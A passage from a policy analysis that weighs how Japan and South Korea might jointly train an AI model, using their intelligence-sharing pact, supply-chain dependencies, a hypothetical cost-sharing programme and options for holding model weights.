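Officials followed up with two meetings in February. Division directors from the foreign ministries met in Tokyo on the 5th to discuss AI policy, international rules and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. They agreed to meet regularly, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026). On the 27th, more senior officials from the communications ministries met in Seoul for 75 minutes to discuss AI, technical standards and cybersecurity, and introduced companies that wanted to enter the other country's market (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Second Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum* (2026)). In their June statement, the defence ministers promised only "continuing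 discussions", as Park reported.

None of these meetings produced shared computers, data or money. Governments have to talk first, though, and *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee has accepted an invitation to visit Japan in January 2027. But both countries have been pursuing AI partnerships elsewhere. *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* (News On Japan) reports that Japan agreed in October 2026 to set up a high-level AI dialogue with Germany.

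South Korea joined an AI standards pact without Japan on 11 June 2026. *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that South Korea's standards agency signed a memorandum with its counterparts in Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada. The five will draft common definitions and test methods, try them out in manufacturing and health care, and submit the drafts to the international committee on AI standards. The pact does not include a joint model, and Japan can still take part in the international committee. But four of the five countries are also among the five that KAIST named as bridge powers, so South Korea already has working ties with the most likely partners in a pooled project.

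*Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes South Korea's main AI strategy as a combination of a domestic model and close ties to American companies. Nvidia has promised the country 260,000 advanced AI chips by 2030. The government also runs a competition to develop a South Korean model by 2027, and entrants must design and train their models from scratch in South Korea. It eliminated Naver for using an image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model trained jointly with Japan would presumably also be ineligible, so Seoul would have to run the joint project alongside its national one and justify paying for both.

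### Korean memory and Japanese materials

The two countries would bring different strengths to a joint project. Japan has leading robot makers and decades of factory data. South Korea has competitive language models and produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to a count cited by Brookings. It also dominates high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. In a 2026 brief for the Asia Society, Chanlett-Avery and Lee put Samsung and SK Hynix's combined share of world supply at roughly 90 percent.

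South Korean companies rely on Japanese supplies to make this memory. International Policy Digest's *Why Japan and South Korea Must Coordinate on AI* lists Japanese moulding compounds, bonding equipment, polishing materials and advanced photoresists among those that would be hard to replace in quantity. Photoresist was one of the three materials whose export Japan restricted in 2019.

This dependence could discourage either government from breaking up a joint project, since each could hurt the other's industry. It could also tempt a government to use its position as leverage, and Japan could do so more easily. Japan sells materials directly to South Korean factories, so it can single out South Korea, as it did in 2019. South Korean memory mostly reaches Japan inside Nvidia processors. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of these, and Seoul could hardly withhold memory from them without also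 disrupting an American company's sales.

But using this leverage would also hurt Japan. If restrictions slowed production at Samsung and SK Hynix, Nvidia would have fewer processors to sell to everyone, including Noetra, and Washington would probably intervene much sooner than it did in 2019. A brief licensing delay would do less damage and be harder to identify as retaliation. Mutual dependence therefore protects better against a complete cut-off than against smaller acts of pressure.

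South Korea also has a diplomatic reason to stay on good terms with Japan. It wants to join the Group of Seven, and Chanlett-Avery and Lee think it will probably need Japan's support to do so.

### How sharing a model differs from sharing secrets

Intelligence partners exchange separate items, so if Seoul dislikes how Tokyo handled one radar track, it can withhold the next. Members of a joint AI project put everything into a single model and may get nothing useful until late in training, so they have fewer chances to test each other with small contributions. They also have less reason to behave well once the model is finished. A government that misuses one secret may receive no more, but one that already has the finished weights has little to lose, unless it wants a share of the next model.

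A recipient can return or destroy a file, but engineers have no reliable way to remove what data from South Korean plants contributed to a trained model, because training makes small changes to billions of the model's numbers. It would also be unclear who counted as the model's originating party. If both governments did, GSOMIA's third-party rule would give each a veto over sharing the model with any other country.

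Under GSOMIA, the two governments share secrets with each other. In an AI project, companies would own much of the data and equipment and employ most of the engineers. Sony, Honda, NEC and SoftBank all take part in Noetra's research, and each has its own contractors. GSOMIA's rules for clearing and inspecting contractors could be extended to them, though this would probably cause long delays. The LINE breach, which began with one contractor's infected computer, shows why governments would want such checks. SoftBank's involvement would also be awkward, because many South Koreans suspected that it would gain from Japan's pressure on Naver.

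Military information often goes out of date. A missile track is most useful in the minutes after a launch, although revealing what a radar can detect may do harm for years. Model weights, by contrast, keep their abilities. Newer models may reduce their commercial value, but a model that could help someone break into a power company's network would remain dangerous until the network's flaws were fixed.

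Weights are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, the transfer would take about 27 minutes:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

The copy needed to continue training is several times larger but still small enough to move in a few hours.

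Careless handling by a former partner would do more damage after a joint AI project than after an intelligence pact, because it would endanger the whole model rather than a stock of ageing reports. An inspector could confirm that one computer no longer held the weights, but not that no other copy existed. Abecassis and colleagues hope that more secure hardware will make it safer to use computers in another country. Such hardware might limit what a host could do with a machine the partners knew about, but it would not reveal a copy made earlier.

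### A hypothetical 18-month programme

Suppose Japan and South Korea agree to spend 18 months training a model for factory robots and adopt GSOMIA's terms, including yearly renewal and ninety days' notice. Each pays half of a $2 billion budget. They spend $1.2 billion at the start on computers, which they install in Japan, and the remaining $800 million evenly over the 18 months. Manufacturers in both countries supply data. The programme and its amounts are invented for illustration.

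The deadline for leaving at the end of the first year falls on about day 275, just over nine months after the start. This is either government's only chance to leave before the training ends. A government that misses the deadline must stay until month 24, six months after the programme is over. A dispute in month eight would therefore endanger the project, but one that began in month ten would come too late for either government to leave over it before the training ended.

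If South Korea gives notice in month nine, on the last permitted day, because of a trade dispute, the agreement ends in month 12 with a third of the training left. By then the partners have spent $1.2 billion plus two-thirds of $800 million, or about $1.73 billion. South Korea has paid half of that, about $867 million, and saves only $133 million by leaving. It would have no financial reason to leave, but it might still give notice as a threat, since it would have three months to bargain before the notice took effect.

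| Asset | Where it is in month 12 | What GSOMIA's terms would settle | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Japan | Nothing about ownership | Whether Japan must pay South Korea for its half |
| South Korean factory data | Copied to the site in Japan | Japan must keep protecting the data | Whether Japan may go on training with it |
| Partly trained weights | Japan, and South Korea if it kept a backup | Each side must protect what it received from the other | Who supplied a model that both sides built |
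| Engineers' knowledge | With the engineers | Staff must keep classified details secret | Whether they may use the same methods in a national project |

Japan would be in the stronger position. It could pay South Korea's remaining share, an extra $133 million, and finish the model alone, though it would lose the South Korean engineers. South Korea could object that it had supplied its data for a joint model, and that using the data for a Japanese one was a new purpose requiring its written approval. Japan could reply that it was still training the same model for the same robots. GSOMIA's terms would then require the two governments to consult, but no third party would have the power to settle the dispute.

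If Japan left instead, South Korea would be even worse off. It might have a backup of the weights, but the computers it had helped pay for would be in Japan. The government that hosts the computers can threaten to leave more credibly, so choosing the site would be one of the most important decisions in the negotiations.

### Separate compartments or shared stakes

International Policy Digest argues that deep integration between the two countries is "politically infeasible" because of the LINE dispute, worries about control of data, differences in regulation and lasting distrust. It favours what it calls compartmentalised trust, in which each country keeps its own data and models and cooperates on limited tasks. They could plan together for shortages of chips or data-centre capacity, agree on how to audit and test AI systems, and exchange researchers for fixed periods.

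Their past military cooperation gives this view some support. The two countries kept exchanging separate reports through the 2019 crisis, and the missile-warning link lets each benefit from the other's radars without connecting the radars directly. After the 2023 breach, LY and Naver separated their computer systems, but Naver kept its shares. In each case cooperation survived because the two sides could limit what they exposed to each other.

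"Infeasible" is still too strong. GSOMIA looked impossible after the failed signing of 2012, but the two governments signed it four years later. Compartmentalised cooperation also has limits, because common tests and planning meetings do not provide the computing power to train a large model. International Policy Digest's programme may be enough to make each country's AI safer and its supplies more secure, but it would not give either country an alternative to American and Chinese models.

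Brookings acknowledges that Japan and South Korea still have concerns about trust and technology transfer, but expects shared stakes to keep members in the project. Companies would invest because governments had promised to buy their products, and a government that left would lose customers as well as access to the model. The paper cites Airbus as a favourable example, since it had its own capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. It also warns of a repeat of Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a serious competitor to the American providers.

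Airbus is an encouraging example of what joint industry can achieve, but it is a less useful guide to what happens when a country leaves. A country that left a joint AI project could take a working copy of the model on a portable drive, which is not possible with an aircraft. Shared stakes would have been weak protection in 2019, when both governments accepted costs to their companies in a dispute about history and honour. They would probably help most in ordinary disagreements over money or access.

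Members could partly combine the two approaches. They could pool the first and most expensive stage of training, and each could then adapt the model at home with its own sensitive data. That would keep the most sensitive material out of the shared model, but members would still have to agree on who held the first-stage weights.

### Terms that could make a project harder to break

The simplest remedy is a longer commitment, which would let partners leave only between training one model and the next. Japan's agreement with Germany, which neither side can leave in its first ten years, shows that Tokyo will sometimes accept such a term. But a government that could not leave might still recall its engineers or stop sending data. Paying in advance would reduce this risk. In the hypothetical programme, South Korea could place its whole $1 billion in a joint account at the start and forfeit whatever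 remained if it left. It would then save no money by leaving, though a legislature might be reluctant to approve the payment.

Deciding who holds the model's weights is harder. If both countries hold complete copies, neither can lock the other out, but either can leave the project and keep the model. If only the host holds a copy, the other partner depends on the host's goodwill. The partners could also encrypt the stored weights and split the key among three custodians, such as Japan, South Korea and Canada, so that any two together can unlock them.

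The method, called secret sharing, hides the key, a number *k*, in the equation of a line, *f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax*, where *a* is chosen at random. Each custodian receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal *k*, which is its value at *x* = 0. With the right arithmetic, a single point reveals nothing about *k*. A country that left could not open the stored weights alone or stop the other two from opening them.

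The protection has a large gap, because computers normally have to decrypt weights to use them. The host could copy the model during training, and so could any country that ran it later. Federated learning, which the article on the OECD's site recommends, lets countries train a common model without sending their data abroad. But in its usual form, it sends the current model to every site, which gives more people access to the weights. The partners could avoid the custody problem by publishing the model, but then they could not withhold it from a member that left, or from anyone else.

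An arbitration panel, which GSOMIA lacks, could decide what Japan owed for the computers and whether it could keep using South Korean data. It would work best in disputes over money, since the partners could authorise it to pay from the joint account. It could do little about a secret copy. The governments would also have to appoint the panel before any dispute began, because either might refuse arbitration afterwards, as South Korea did in 2019 when Japan requested it over forced labour.

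Separating the project from trade disputes would address the most direct cause of the GSOMIA crisis. The two trade ministries took a step in this direction in March 2026. Under METI's *Japan–Republic of Korea Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement* (2026), either side can call an emergency meeting within five days if supplies are disrupted. The Japanese fact sheet says both sides will "endeavor to minimize" unnecessary trade restrictions and can request consultations about them. The South Korean account, in Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Launch Industrial and Trade Policy Dialogue*, describes a stronger commitment to refrain from harmful measures and to consult beforehand if either country needed to take any.

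The difference would have mattered in 2019, when Japan's controls took effect three days after the announcement. The emergency meeting could have come too late under the Japanese description, while the South Korean one would have required Japan to raise the matter first. METI's later *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (2026) mentions avoiding unnecessary export restrictions only as something to explore for oil products. The two governments do at least have more regular contact than before the crisis, since METI lists several export-control dialogues with South Korea in 2023 and 2024. For a joint project, they could go further and approve its essential materials and chips in advance for the full 18 months. But no clause could stop voters from linking the project to a trade dispute, just as GSOMIA was linked to export controls despite having no legal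 connection with them.

Wider membership would make one country's departure less damaging. Suppose each member contributes equally and has a 5 percent chance of leaving before the training ends. With two members, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, and the project then loses at least half of its resources. With six members, the chance that at least one leaves rises to about 26 percent, but the project then usually loses only a sixth of its resources. The chance of losing half or more falls to about 0.2 percent. More members would also make majority voting possible and provide a custodian or mediator who is not involved in the dispute. South Korean voters might find it easier to accept Japan as one of six partners than as the only one, just as Seoul found TISA easier to sign than GSOMIA.

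The calculation assumes that members decide independently, which might not be true if the United States opposed the project. According to Brookings, Washington could attach conditions to sales of AI chips or use its defence ties to discourage allies from joining. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter telling recipients they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it.

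A larger group can also bring new disputes. Taiwan News attributes the failure of Chip 4, a semiconductor grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to tensions among its members and pressure from China. A group that included Canada, the UK and Germany would avoid the question of Taiwan's status, but every likely member would still depend on American chips and, in most cases, on American protection. In November 2019 Washington used its influence to keep Japan and South Korea in GSOMIA, and it could use the same influence to push both out of an AI project it disliked.
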